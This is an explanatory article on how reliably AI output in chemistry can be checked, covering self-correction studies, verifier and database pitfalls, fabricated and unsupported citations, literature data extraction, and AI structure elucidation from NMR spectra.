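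They also tried a more elaborate method, Chain-of-Verification, in which the model drafts an answer, writes questions that test its claims, answers those separately, and then revises the draft. This took four calls to the model for each original question instead of one. Formula errors fell from 21.7% to 18.8%, crystal-symmetry errors rose from 5.8% to 6.0%, and formation-energy errors stayed at about 30%.

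A model that never learned the formula of sotorasib can't find it by rereading its own answer. Outside chemistry, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) had already reported that models of the time could not improve their reasoning without outside feedback.

Later work suggests that whether models benefit from reviewing their own answers depends on the task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested this with five models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* On logic puzzles where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, the review removed an average of 66% of the errors, and the models changed at most 2.1% of their answers from right to wrong. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, accuracy rose by only 1 to 7 percentage points, and the models changed 6% to 9% of their answers from right to wrong.

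A model can catch only some chemical errors from a compound's structure. Given the SMILES string of compound 12, it can recount the atoms and notice a wrong formula, but it can't tell from the string that a melting point is wrong.

Noticing an error and fixing it also seem to be separate abilities. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) tested some much older models. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its own errors and corrected 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. When given its own guess about where the error lay, GPT-3.5 corrected only 15.5%. Polat and colleagues' second detector had a similar limitation, since it pointed to a possible error without supplying the right value.

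A model's stated confidence is not a good substitute for a check. In Polat and colleagues' study, the models' average confidence was 87% and they were right 83% of the time, but their confidence in individual answers was off by an average of about 14 points. The share of an answer's claims that passed the verifier was a better guide, with an average error of about 9 points.

### When the reference is the wrong comparison

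The verifier flagged 116 band gaps as wrong, but 107 of them were right. The models had given measured band gaps, and the verifier had compared them with the Materials Project's calculated ones. The Materials Project's *Electronic Structure* documentation reports that calculated gaps were about 40% too low on average across 237 compounds. Some known insulators appear in the database as metals. A few gaps are listed as zero because of the software that reads the calculations, and the project advises users to recompute those.

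Since models accept most corrections, a correction loop here would have replaced over a hundred correct measurements with worse numbers, each traceable to a respectable database. Polat and colleagues kept band gaps out of their main results on property errors. Their rule is to decide beforehand whether measured or calculated values count, to accept either if both are documented, and never to "correct" a measured value to a calculated one. But if either is accepted, a model that presents a calculated gap as a measurement will pass.

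This problem mostly didn't affect formation energy, because the calculated and measured values differ by only about 0.11 electronvolts per atom on average, within the verifier's tolerance of 0.15. But it can also affect physical constants. The Sackur–Tetrode constant, used to work out the entropy of a gas, has a different value at each of two standard pressures. The verifier marked models wrong for giving the modern value until the researchers fixed the pressure.

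Many solids have no measured value to check an answer against, and different methods of calculation give different values. Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026), in *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, connected Claude Opus 5.5 to their own database of about 15 million calculations and asked it for a new solar-cell material. It proposed Sr2ZnP2, which chemists had made once, in 2011, and for which it found no measured band gap. The standard method gives a gap of 0.80 electronvolts, a method that is usually more accurate gives 1.50, and a fast prediction model had estimated 1.63. A verifier that held only the first value would have rejected both of the better ones. Pires and colleagues attach a written description to each tool, stating how large its errors are, because an agent will otherwise confidently repeat the tool's mistakes.

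The result of a check can also depend on which database is used. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *MatQuery*, took about 10,000 records from each of six materials databases and grouped those with the same chemical composition. Among groups with at least two band gaps, the values differed by more than 0.5 electronvolts in 31.6%. Formation energies differed by more than 0.1 electronvolts per atom in 55.7% of groups, and a difference of 0.1 is already most of the tolerance Polat and colleagues allowed.

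The records disagree partly because they describe different crystals. Silicon dioxide, for example, exists in many forms. One group of four records for it listed band gaps of 0, 4.6, 5.5 and 5.5 electronvolts. Three of those records specified a crystal symmetry, and each symmetry was different. But when Zhang and Chen compared only records with the same reported symmetry, band gaps still differed by more than 0.5 electronvolts in 23.6% of the groups.

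Some database records are wrong. *LitMOF* (2025) cites an audit of 14 databases of metal-organic frameworks, porous solids in which organic molecules link metal atoms. In that audit, 51% of the entries, more than 1.9 million structures, broke basic rules about how many bonds an atom can form or how much charge it can carry. An automatic check against those entries could reject a correct structure because it doesn't match the faulty record.

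### Claims the program cannot read or look up

Many failures occur at the extraction step, when a program reads formulas and values from the AI's answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 50% of its formulas wrong, and the verifier corrected almost none of them because the model wrote subscript numerals, as in C₉H₈O₄, and the program could read only ordinary digits. In the Chain-of-Verification test, the program misread about a quarter of the formation energies because they contained a typographic minus sign.

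Such a fault can also make a verifier look better than it is. In the first analysis of the physical constants, the loop seemed to raise accuracy from 84% to 99%. The researchers checked the flagged answers line by line and found that about 23 of the 29 "errors" were correct values in scientific notation, which the program had misread by dropping the powers of ten. When asked for corrections, the models rewrote the same values in a plainer format, and the program scored them as repaired. After the researchers fixed the program, accuracy was 95.0% without the loop and 95.7% with it.

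Once the program has read a claim, it still has to find the right database entry, and chemical names are one obstacle. *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (2025) describes an audit of 1,724 chemical names that a rule-based program tried to turn into structures. The rule-based program got 87.5% right and could not resolve 10.6%, nearly all of them shorthand for reagents, such as KOtBu, a common strong base. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a language model, got 75.6% of those difficult names right.

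Crystals are harder to look up than molecules because a name or formula may not identify which form is meant. When Polat and colleagues tried searching for every answer in advance, the search found a symmetry for only 27 of 127 crystals and a formation energy for 23 of 101. For rutile, one form of titanium dioxide, it returned the symmetry of a different form because the program took the most stable one in the database. Their verifier avoids this mistake by using the named form, but it needs a readable symmetry in the model's answer, and only 54% of the answers had one.

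Databases of measured properties tend to be small. NIST's *Computational Chemistry Comparison and Benchmark Database*, which the verifier used for the electric dipole moments of molecules, covers 2,186 atoms and small molecules in the gas phase. All but a few have fewer than 15 atoms other than hydrogen, while Compound 12 has 23.

A program can also verify every fact in an answer and still miss an error in the conclusion. Polat and colleagues wrote 52 tasks whose final answer depended on a checkable fact, such as working out a molar mass from a formula. Correcting the facts did not improve the final answers. Accuracy was 83% without the verifier and 80% with it. The program did not check the arithmetic, and most of its flags had no bearing on the result. When the researchers had it compute the final quantity from the verified fact, accuracy reached 90%. Almost all of that gain came from Qwen3-235B,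 which went from 73% to 100%.

A new substance such as compound 12 has no database entry, but it can still be checked against chemical rules. In *MolLean* (Li and Bian, 2026), a model builds molecules step by step in a formal language while a program tracks the atoms and bonds. The program rejects a step that gives carbon a fifth bond, or a false count of atoms, and returns the reason to the model, which can revise its work up to eight times. When the task was to produce a molecule with a given number of atoms of some element, the share of correct answers rose from 42.0% to 88.8%.

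The gain was smaller when the model had to produce a particular molecule from a verbal description. In that task, 79.0% of its attempts passed every check, but only 33.1% gave the right molecule. The program can test only the claims that the model states. In one case, the program rejected the correct salt on a technicality, then accepted a revised answer in which the model had left out both the chloride and its claim about the chloride.

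Checking a claim that a new solid is stable takes at least a quantum-mechanical calculation. Pires and colleagues note that the typical error of these calculations is about as large as the margin by which most compounds count as stable, and that chemists have made many compounds that the calculations class as unstable. Checking a claim that a particular recipe will produce the solid requires trying the recipe in a laboratory, which often takes weeks.

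## Do AI-written references and extracted data match the original papers?

Many chemical facts aren't in any database, so the only way to check them is to read the paper that reported them. A paper cited in an AI-written answer may not exist, or may not support the claim. An AI system that extracts data from a paper may also copy a number correctly but leave out a condition it depends on, such as temperature.

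### Papers that do not exist

A reference gives a paper's authors, title, journal, year, volume and pages, and often its DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to the paper online. A language model can invent any of these. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in the *Nature* feature *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, examine one invented reference. The three authors it names are real, have published together and work on the subject of the supposed article. The volume number is right for the year, and the page numbers fit that volume. The DOI begins like others from the same journal but leads nowhere.

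To estimate how common such references are, Nature worked with Grounded AI, a company that checks references for publishers. Grounded AI randomly sampled more than 4,000 publications from 2025, in all subjects, from Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. Its program looked for every reference in scholarly databases and on the web, then gave each publication a risk score based on the number of serious mismatches and how typical they were of AI. To learn which mistakes are typical, the company had two AI models write 20,000 papers and studied the errors in them.

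Nature's reporters checked the 100 most suspicious publications by hand. In 65, at least one reference cited a publication that did not seem to exist. In 22, the references were genuine, and the program had wrongly flagged them because of things like unusual formatting. The other 13 were unclear, in some cases because the cited article was supposedly in a regional journal in another language.

The 65 publications make up about 1.6% of the sample. Nature's estimate of "more than 110,000" applies that rate to the roughly 7 million scholarly publications that came out in 2025, which gives about 114,000. Because the rate is based on only 65 cases, chance alone could put the figure anywhere from about 90,000 to 145,000. The true number is probably higher, because the reporters did not check a few hundred other publications in the sample that also looked risky, and because the sample left out smaller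 publishers, which have less money for checking.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published a much larger audit as a letter to The Lancet in May 2026. They took 2.5 million biomedical papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a US government archive, published between January 2023 and February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), from a research centre at the University of Minnesota, describes the method:

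1. The program started from about 126 million references. It could check only those that carried a PubMed number, which left 97.1 million. The other 23% dropped out, as HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reported.
2. It retrieved the record filed under each number and compared it with the reference.
3. Where the two disagreed, a series of filters removed harmless differences, such as shortened titles.
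4. It searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A title that was in none of them counted as fabricated, while a title that turned up under a different number counted as an ordinary error.

The program found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. This rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026, up to mid-February. Review articles, which summarise a field, had a rate 57% higher than other papers. According to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers works, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit.

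The system had a precision of 91%, meaning that about 91 of every 100 references it flagged as fabricated really were, so about 360 of the 4,046 it flagged may be real. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that false alarms were the hardest technical problem. A system that wrongly flagged one genuine reference in 10,000 would have raised about 9,700 false alarms here, more than twice the 4,046 references reported. Practical Neurology noted that the researchers did not estimate recall, the share of all fabricated references that the system caught.

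Topaz's program may have missed many fabricated references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from papers in PubMed Central and three archives of preprints (papers posted before peer review). Some real references fail to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers measured the failure rate before chatbots became common and counted only the increase since. In PubMed Central, the increase reached 0.27% of references by August 2025. That is an estimated 8,140 fabricated references in a single month, twice what Topaz's program found in three years.

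Topaz's program would usually have skipped wholly invented papers, because they have no PubMed number unless somebody attaches one by mistake. This probably explains most of the gap. But Zhao and colleagues did not confirm their cases individually, and anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate their estimate.

Poor matching can make many real references look fabricated. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined an audit of 50 survey papers about AI that had classified 939 citations as non-existent. The first audit had read the references from PDF files. When the researchers used the papers' source files instead, they could identify 731 of the 939. None of the 731 was fabricated, and 652 led straight to the cited work. The new audit found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14%), and 11 of the 13 were in two papers.

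### How often this happens in chemistry

None of these audits gives separate results for chemistry. Nature's sample included all subjects but was far too small to divide by field. Topaz studied biomedicine. Zhao and colleagues give rates for seven fields, including physics, medicine and environmental science, but not chemistry. Their method would also be hard to apply to chemistry because they search by title, and many chemistry papers have traditionally left article titles out of their reference lists. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published audit of chemistry journals.

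The most direct evidence comes from a 2026 study in the Journal of Chemical Education by Yulia Sevryugina, a librarian at the University of Michigan, and Diego Vargas. They studied essays from two chemistry courses in which students wrote with the help of ChatGPT, Claude or the university's own chatbot and had to check every reference the chatbot supplied. The University of Michigan Library summarises the study in *Fake It 'Til You Make It*.

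Of 456 references, 47% contained at least one fabricated element, typically a wrong year, issue or volume, so 47% is not the share of papers that did not exist. *Evaluating the Accuracy of AI Generated Sources in Scientific Literature* (Sevryugina and Vargas, 2025) reports an earlier count from the same project. Of the 483 references looked up, 262 (54%) were real and correct, 96 (20%) were real but had errors, and 125 (26%) were fabricated.

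Only 58% of the references that the students verified as authentic were relevant to the essay. That means about 43 of every 100 references were both real and relevant if "authentic" covers every paper that exists, or about 31 if it covers only references that were fully correct. A one-paragraph summary on Sevryugina's library page gives the relevant share as about three-quarters, without explaining the difference.

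References to famous multidisciplinary journals, and to articles with more mentions on Wikipedia and in the media, were more likely to be accurate. References to the specialist chemistry journals that mattered most for the courses were less accurate. Kalai and Vempala's argument about references depends on the works appearing repeatedly in training text, but a specialist chemistry paper may appear only a few times.

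The students knew the references might be fake and were instructed to check and correct them, but 49% of the final reports still contained fabricated references.

Newer models do better, at least when they can search. In *AskChem*, Yan, Martiniani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on thirty chemistry questions that required evidence from several papers. When the model answered from memory, 88.3% of the DOIs it cited existed. On a question about catalysts that turn carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide or formate, 6 of its 14 DOIs did not exist. For the four systems that searched the literature, between 93.7% and 100% of the cited DOIs existed.

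### Real papers that do not support the claim

A working DOI shows that a paper exists, but not that it supports the claim it is cited for. In *MagTrace*, Sun and Peng (2026) tested whether papers support the claims made about magnetic solids. Each magnetic atom in these solids behaves like a tiny compass needle. The material's magnetic order describes which way the needles point and how the pattern repeats through the crystal. Researchers usually determine this order by scattering neutrons off a sample, and they need it as the starting point for many calculations.

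Sun and Peng asked Claude Sonnet 5 for the magnetic orders of 18 materials, with references, six times per material in each of three set-ups. In the first, the model worked from memory. In the second, it received the abstracts from one literature search, typically 67. In the third, it searched four databases repeatedly and read the full text of freely accessible papers. A second model then compared each claim with the abstract of the cited paper, if there was one.

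| How the model answered | Cited abstracts that contradicted the claim |
|---|---|
| From memory | 21 of 122 (17%) |
| After one search | 65 of 1,274 (5%) |
| After repeated searching and reading | 36 of 550 (7%) |

These papers all exist, so a program that checks only for existence would pass them all. For 25% of the magnetic orders that the model gave from memory with a reference that could be looked up, none of the cited titles led to a real paper. Searching makes both problems much rarer but does not eliminate the second. After a search, more of the cited abstracts failed to address the claim than contradicted it.

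The judging model was wrong on 8 of 31 difficult cases that the researchers had labelled by hand, most often because it accepted a claim of a specific magnetic pattern when the abstract described only a general one. It was also given only abstracts, so it would miss a contradiction in the body of a paper. The real rate of unsupported claims is therefore probably higher than the table shows.

Partly correct claims are the hardest to catch. For the iron compounds FePS3 and FePSe3, the model working from memory named the right general type of magnetic order every time but gave the wrong repeat pattern, with a stated confidence of 55 to 90 out of 100. A reader who checked only the type would have missed the error.

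A reference can also support a claim that later work has overturned. MAGNDATA, the main curated collection of measured magnetic orders, holds four entries for Na2Co2TeO6, and two of them record a pattern that researchers have since revised. In repeated searches, the model usually reported both patterns and marked them as disputed, but it gave the current one the higher confidence in only two of six answers.

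Evidence from outside chemistry is older and less favourable. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues, who found that about 30% of the individual statements GPT-4o made with web search lacked support in the sources it cited. It also cites van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internal workings of a model that answers from retrieved documents and found that whether the model attaches a citation is separate from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A well-formed citation is therefore poor evidence that the model used the source.

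Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, considers inaccurate citations a bigger problem than invented ones. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), he called the fabricated references that Topaz counted the "tip of the iceberg". He may well be right, but nobody has measured inaccurate citations on a similar scale, because checking each one means comparing a claim with the contents of the cited paper.

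### How programs extract data from papers

To extract data, researchers give a language model a paper and ask it for the facts. A typical system first converts the paper to plain text and finds the relevant passages. The model then fills in a form with fields for the substance, starting materials, steps, temperatures and measured results. A program checks the form for obvious faults, such as percentages that do not add up to 100, and returns it to the model for correction.

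Researchers score the result against a set of papers that experts have read by hand. Precision is the share of extracted items that are correct, and recall is the share of the items in the paper that the system found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high. A system that extracts only one value, correctly, from a paper containing a hundred has perfect precision, but its F1 is about 0.02.

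Chong and Colindres (2026), in *LitXBench*, tested ten systems on 19 papers about metal alloys, which together contained 1,426 measurements. The best overall was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, running in a tool that lets it write and correct code. It had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.81, so roughly a fifth of what it extracted was wrong and it missed about a fifth of what was there. KnowMat2, a system built specially for extracting materials data, reached a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.43. The best scores varied greatly with the task:

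| What the system had to extract | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| The list of different materials in the paper | 0.98 |
| How each material was processed | 0.88 |
| The measured values for each material | 0.74 |
| The microscopic structure of each material | 0.68 |
| Measured values alone, without matching them to a material | 0.95 |

Models copy numbers well, as the last row shows. Most errors come from deciding which sample a number belongs to. In one paper, two alloys had the same composition but were pressed at different pressures. A system that identifies materials by composition merges them and mixes up their properties. Two papers report a "fracture strain", but one group measured it by squeezing the sample and the other by pulling it, so the values are not comparable.

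Sometimes a paper's wording is indirect. One paper described a structural feature in a sample and said it also occurred in "the other two" alloys, although the researchers had made four. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did not work out from context which two they meant.

Chong and Colindres tested the models on papers with the figures removed. The models date from early 2026 or before, so current models may score higher. All 19 papers are about alloys, so the test doesn't cover difficulties specific to molecular chemistry, such as abbreviated reagent names and compounds that appear only as a number under a drawing.

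### What the papers leave out

Even perfect extraction can only recover what the authors wrote down. Between 2016 and 2019, before modern language models, Wenhao Sun and his colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built a database of 31,782 recipes for making solids, extracted from papers. In *A critical reflection on attempts to machine-learn materials synthesis insights*, Sun and David (2024) explain why it was less useful than they had hoped.

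Some of the faults were in the extraction. The F1 score was 93% for chemical compositions but only 51% for all the details of a recipe together. An early version of the system identified 53,538 paragraphs describing the synthesis of a solid but could turn only 15,144 of them (28%) into a balanced chemical reaction.

Other faults were in the papers themselves. When the researchers checked 100 of the paragraphs by hand, 30 did not name all the starting materials and products, so no expert could have reconstructed the reaction from those paragraphs either. Chemists also told Sun about details that are rarely published. Some oxynitrides, which are solids containing both oxygen and nitrogen, are easier to make in winter than in summer, and how someone grinds the powders can affect a battery material's performance.

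The recipes also reflect chemists' habits. About 80% of those for the superconductor YBCO and related compounds start from barium carbonate, which needs many hours of baking and regrinding, although barium peroxide can produce YBCO in 25 minutes. A model that learns from these recipes will recommend the slow method, even if the system extracted every recipe correctly.

Sun and David found the strange-looking recipes the most useful. The database kept the DOI of each recipe, so Sun could read the original papers. One group had struggled to make Sr2FeMoO6 from three powders at once and succeeded by combining two of them first. This gave Sun and his colleagues a general idea about how powders react in pairs, which they later confirmed in experiments. They could not have got that idea from a table of temperatures and times without the references.

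### A quotation for every claim

AskChem, the system Yan and colleagues used in their test of DOIs, held 2.4 million claims from 147,000 chemistry papers in mid-2026. A language model extracts the claims from each paper as short statements, such as the performance of one catalyst. Each claim's record must include the paper's DOI and a word-for-word quotation. If no single passage contains the whole claim, the record gives the location of the evidence in the paper. A program rejects any record without these fields.

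A user can open the paper and check in seconds whether the quotation is there, which makes an invented paper or number much easier to catch. Yan and colleagues describe the result as "traceability rather than full semantic correctness". A model can quote a sentence accurately and still misunderstand it, for instance by crediting a result to the wrong catalyst. Nobody has measured how often AskChem does this. The test with GPT-5.5 checked whether the DOIs existed and whether the papers were on topic (about 87% were), but not whether the answers were right.

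The quotation may also be too short to include the conditions behind a result. One AskChem record concerns a nickel catalyst that converts carbon dioxide to carbon monoxide. Its quotation gives a "Faradaic efficiency" of 98%, meaning that 98% of the electric charge went into making the product. That figure depends strongly on the voltage, which the quotation omits. AskChem is prone to this problem because it processes large numbers of papers from their titles and abstracts alone, and abstracts tend to give the best number without its conditions.

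An accurate quotation repeats any error in the paper it comes from. Before chemists discovered that the reported structure of HHCA was wrong, a record of that structure with an exact quotation and a working DOI would have passed every check AskChem makes.

### Tracing a yield to its source

Suppose the student has now published the preparation of compound 12. All the numbers in this example are invented except the calculated ones. The abstract ends "affording the amide in up to 92% yield". An extraction program reads the abstract and stores "compound 12, yield 92%" with the DOI and the quotation, but no temperature or scale. Another chemist who wants to make the compound checks the record.

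1. The chemist opens the DOI and compares the paper's title and authors with the record. They match, so the paper exists and is the right one.
2. The chemist searches the paper for "92". Apart from the abstract, it appears once, in the fifth row of a table in which the student compared reaction conditions.
3. The chemist reads along that row and checks that the value has not slipped from a neighbouring one. In row four, the yield is 71%. *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* describes a system of several AI models that extracts reactions from papers, and the instructions for its checking step call misaligned rows "the most damaging error".
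4. The chemist reads the footnotes. The general one gives the temperature as 25 °C unless a row is marked otherwise. Row five has a small letter beside it, which leads to "at 60 °C". A program that missed the letter would have recorded 92% at 25 °C, which is worse than a blank, because the record would look complete. At 25 °C, the reaction gave only 71%.
5. The chemist looks for the scale and the type of yield. The footnote states that each test used 0.1 millimoles, enough for at most 32 milligrams of product, and that the student estimated the yields from NMR spectra of the crude mixture. Nobody purified or weighed the product of row five.
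6. The chemist turns to the supporting information for the full procedure. There the student used one millimole at 60 °C and isolated 270 milligrams, an 85% yield. It is lower than 92% partly because purification always loses some material.
7. If the exact yield matters, the chemist asks the student for the notebook and the purity data. Correcting for the salt would lower it to 81%.

The corrected record should list two entries: 92% by NMR at 60 °C on 0.1 millimoles, and 85% isolated at 60 °C on one millimole, with a note about purity. The second is more useful to a chemist planning to make the compound. A much larger batch could give a different yield, because large volumes heat and mix less evenly.

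A more detailed form would prevent some of these losses. A sample record in *RxnExBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems extract reactions from papers, labels a 61% yield as isolated and lists the solvent, the time (16 hours) and the temperature (0 °C rising to room temperature). But it gives the amounts of the chemicals as ratios, such as three parts of iodine to one of starting material. These ratios would be the same for a few milligrams or several kilograms, so a chemist would still need the supporting information to find the scale of the reaction.

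## Can AI correctly work out a molecule's structure from its spectra?

The best AI systems now do about as well as chemistry graduate students on small molecules with clean spectra, but they are usually wrong on drug-sized molecules unless they are also given the starting materials.

Chemists use software that interprets spectra for verification, which checks whether a proposed structure fits a spectrum, and for elucidation, which looks for an unknown structure using a spectrum and usually a formula. Verification is easier, but a good fit can be misleading because a wrong structure may also fit.

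### Three isomers with the same mass

Methoxybenzaldehyde is a benzene ring with a methoxy group and an aldehyde group (CHO). The two groups can sit next to each other on the ring (the ortho isomer), one position further apart (meta) or opposite each other (para). All three isomers have the formula C8H8O2 and a mass of 136.0524, so an accurate mass measurement can't distinguish them.

Proton NMR easily distinguishes the para isomer because its ring gives two signals, like the methoxy ring of compound 12, while the ortho and meta isomers each give four. Those two are harder to tell apart, but in the meta isomer one ring hydrogen sits alone between the two groups, so its signal shows only very fine splitting. The aldehyde hydrogen also appears near 10.5 parts per million in the ortho isomer and near 10.0 in the meta isomer.

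Suppose a student has made the meta isomer but believes it is the ortho one. A program that compares the formula, mass, number of hydrogens and number of distinct signals won't detect the error, because both isomers match on all of these. It has to compare peak positions, with a tolerance tighter than the 0.5 ppm gap between the isomers' aldehyde signals. Even that can fail, because different isomers can have very similar spectra. *Advancing Drug Discovery with Enhanced Chemical Understanding via Asymmetric Contrastive Multimodal Learning* (2023) gives an example of two clearly different isomers whose proton spectra are nearly identical.

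Working out an unknown structure is harder than checking a proposed one because there are many more structures to rule out. Someone who starts with only the formula C8H8O2 must consider methyl benzoate, phenylacetic acid and many odder arrangements of the same atoms. Programs often predict a spectrum for each candidate and compare it with the measured one, so each extra candidate adds a chance that a wrong structure will match by accident. *Impact of noise on inverse design* (2023) tested this with calculated spectra and found that larger prediction errors are tolerable when there are fewer candidates. For one compound from a gentian plant, commercial software generated 197,109 structures, according to *Gentiana capitata Buch.–Ham. ex D.Don Cell Suspension Culture as a New Source*. The best two were almost tied, scoring 5.089 and 5.103 on one measure of the difference between predicted and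 measured peaks.

Verification programs avoid this search, so they can miss a better candidate. Peter Howe of AstraZeneca, in an abstract for a March 2026 meeting (NMRDG's *Structure 2026*), warned that the match scores of right and wrong structures overlap considerably. Howe considers it more robust to score several structures at once. DP4, a widely used method from Jonathan Goodman's group at Cambridge, does this by dividing 100% of the probability among a list of structures. If the list contains only the ortho and para isomers and the sample is meta, DP4 will still rate one of those wrong structures as the more probable. Its successor, DP5, estimates whether a single structure fits the spectrum, without assuming that the right one is on the list.

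### The system from Jena

*End-to-end multimodal structure elucidation from raw spectra* (Mirza, Patiny and Jablonka, 2026) describes SECS, a program for working out molecular structures from a group at Jena, Berlin and the Swiss company Zakodium. The user supplies the molecule's formula and any combination of four spectra: proton NMR, carbon NMR, infrared, and HSQC, which links each hydrogen to the carbon that carries it. The user doesn't have to pick out the peaks by hand first.

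1. Neural networks turn each spectrum, and each molecule, into a list of numbers. The researchers trained the networks so that a molecule and its own spectra get similar lists.
2. The program searches PubChem for molecules of similar composition whose lists are closest to those of the spectra.
3. It alters these molecules by adding, removing or changing atoms and bonds, keeps the versions that match best, and repeats this for 15 rounds.
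4. It returns a ranked list, typically of 20 structures, each with a score.

The score, R, is the average similarity between the molecule and the spectra, minus a penalty for a wrong formula:

R = average similarity − W/T

W is the number of wrong atoms and T is the total number of atoms. When the rescaled score was above 0.94, the top structure was right about 94% of the time. This result is for calculated spectra like those in the training data, so it doesn't show how far to trust a score on a measured spectrum.

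The success rates depend heavily on the test:

| Test compounds | Spectra | Right structure ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Molecules from patents | Calculated | 82% |
| 34 in-house compounds | Measured | 88% |
| 323 small compounds from the Chemotion repository | Measured | 28% |
| All 1,486 compounds from Chemotion | Measured | 10% |

The university's announcement, as printed in Analytik NEWS's *Artificial intelligence evaluates chemical spectra in minutes* (2026), reports a success rate of more than 80% but omits that these spectra were calculated. Chemotion, where chemists deposit their own data, is a better guide to ordinary use. The 323 small compounds have at most 15 non-hydrogen atoms, and for the other 1,163 the figures imply a success rate of only about 5%. Compound 12 has 23 non-hydrogen atoms, so it belongs with the larger compounds.

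Mirza and colleagues also gave 20 of the small Chemotion compounds to six chemists, three of them NMR specialists. The chemists had each compound's proton spectrum and formula and could use databases. They took 13.2 hours on average to finish the set, and the best of them solved fewer than half. SECS solved 0.8 more compounds than the chemists' average. With 20 problems and six people, this supports little more than rough parity. The results also show how little a proton spectrum can establish on its own. In a laboratory, a chemist who got stuck would measure another spectrum.

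SECS does not fully handle stereochemistry, the arrangement of atoms in space, and it can't yet work out the components of a mixture. Mirza describes it as a way to get a second opinion.

### Calculated and measured spectra

Calculated spectra are often used for training because a program can produce millions of them, while measured spectra with known structures are scarce. The first version of SECS, trained on clean calculated spectra, solved none of the 34 in-house compounds from their measured proton spectra. The researchers then made the calculated spectra more realistic with changes such as noise, uneven baselines, broader peaks and impurities, described in *Teaching a machine to read raw spectroscopic data*, and the rate rose to 38%. Further training on measured spectra of about 2,370 other compounds raised it to 56%, and adding carbon spectra raised it to 88%.

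In real spectra, the solvent shifts some peaks, signals overlap, and impurities add peaks of their own. The simulation leaves out these effects, so a model trained only on simulated spectra may interpret an impurity's peak as part of the molecule.

In *NMRGym*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested structure prediction from measured spectra on a larger scale. They collected proton and carbon NMR data for 269,999 molecules and split them so that no core framework appeared in both the training and test sets. ChefNMR, a model trained on calculated spectra, found the right structure for 0.02% of the test molecules. After further training on measured data, its larger version reached 1.93%. The best result, 17.92%, came from NMR-Solver, which searched a database of more than 106 million compounds and used each molecule's formula to narrow the search.

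Training on simulated data can't fully explain these low numbers, because the same ChefNMR model, without further training, had solved 56% of a set of measured spectra collected for teaching. NMRGym's molecules include complicated natural products, and its records leave out the coupling constants that describe how signals split. Scores also depend on whether the stereochemistry must be correct. In *A large-scale foundation model enables simulation-to-real adaptation* (2026), a newer system searching a library of NMRGym molecules ranked the right one first 15.5% of the time with that requirement and 43.2% without it.

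Training on enough measured spectra can close much of the gap. In *Synergistic cross-modal learning for experimental NMR-based structure elucidation*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used about a million measured spectra from the literature, and their system ranked the right structure, including its stereochemistry, first about 75% of the time. But the test spectra came from the same collection as the training spectra and were peak lists that chemists had already tidied for publication.

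### What Claude solved, and what it needed

General-purpose language models can also attempt to work out structures without special training on spectra. In *How Claude performs on NMR prediction and structure elucidation*, Kamber (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on 15 compounds from chemistry preprints. The model received each compound's accurate mass and the published peak lists from its one-dimensional proton and carbon NMR spectra. It had three attempts at each compound, could offer up to three ranked structures per attempt, and did not have to get the stereochemistry right.

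With this information alone, the model found the published structures of eight simpler compounds on all 24 attempts. For seven denser compounds, with features such as fused rings, Anthropic also supplied the structure of the starting material, but no reagents or conditions. The model succeeded on 18 of those 21 attempts. Kamber states that the model needed this help for the denser compounds but gives no success rate without it.

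Compound 12 shows how much it helps to know the starting material. Swapping its fluorine and methoxy group gives a different amide with the same formula, mass and number of proton and carbon signals. The peak positions differ, but a model has to interpret them correctly. A chemist who knows that the student started from 4-methoxybenzoic acid can rule out the swapped structure at once. *Context-Aware Automated NMR Structure Elucidation* (2026) describes a specialised model from a Stanford group that applies the same idea by taking likely precursors as input alongside the spectra.

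Anthropic's test was small, and a chemist had chosen compounds whose data were complete and self-consistent. The peak lists also made the task easier, because authors write them after deciding on a structure and usually leave out stray peaks.

Espejo Morales, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *NMR Elucidation as an Agentic Search Problem, Not a Modeling Problem*, removed that advantage by giving the AI the instruments' raw data files (FIDs) and the formula. They tested Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as coding agents, which could write their own analysis programs but had no internet access. They also built an agent with ready-made NMR tools and reference tables, and it worked best with the Chinese model Kimi K2.6. An answer with the wrong stereochemistry counted as wrong.

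| Who interpreted the spectra | 236 teaching compounds | 15 small molecules | 34 drug-like molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, coding agent | 56% | 24% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5, coding agent | 62% | 40% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 with NMR tools | 81% | 71% | 21% |
| Graduate students | not tested | 67% | not tested |

Opus 4.7 got a perfect score on Anthropic's simpler compounds but 24% on small molecules in this test. The compounds and scoring rules differed, so the drop can't be attributed to the raw files alone, but tools for processing those files evidently help.

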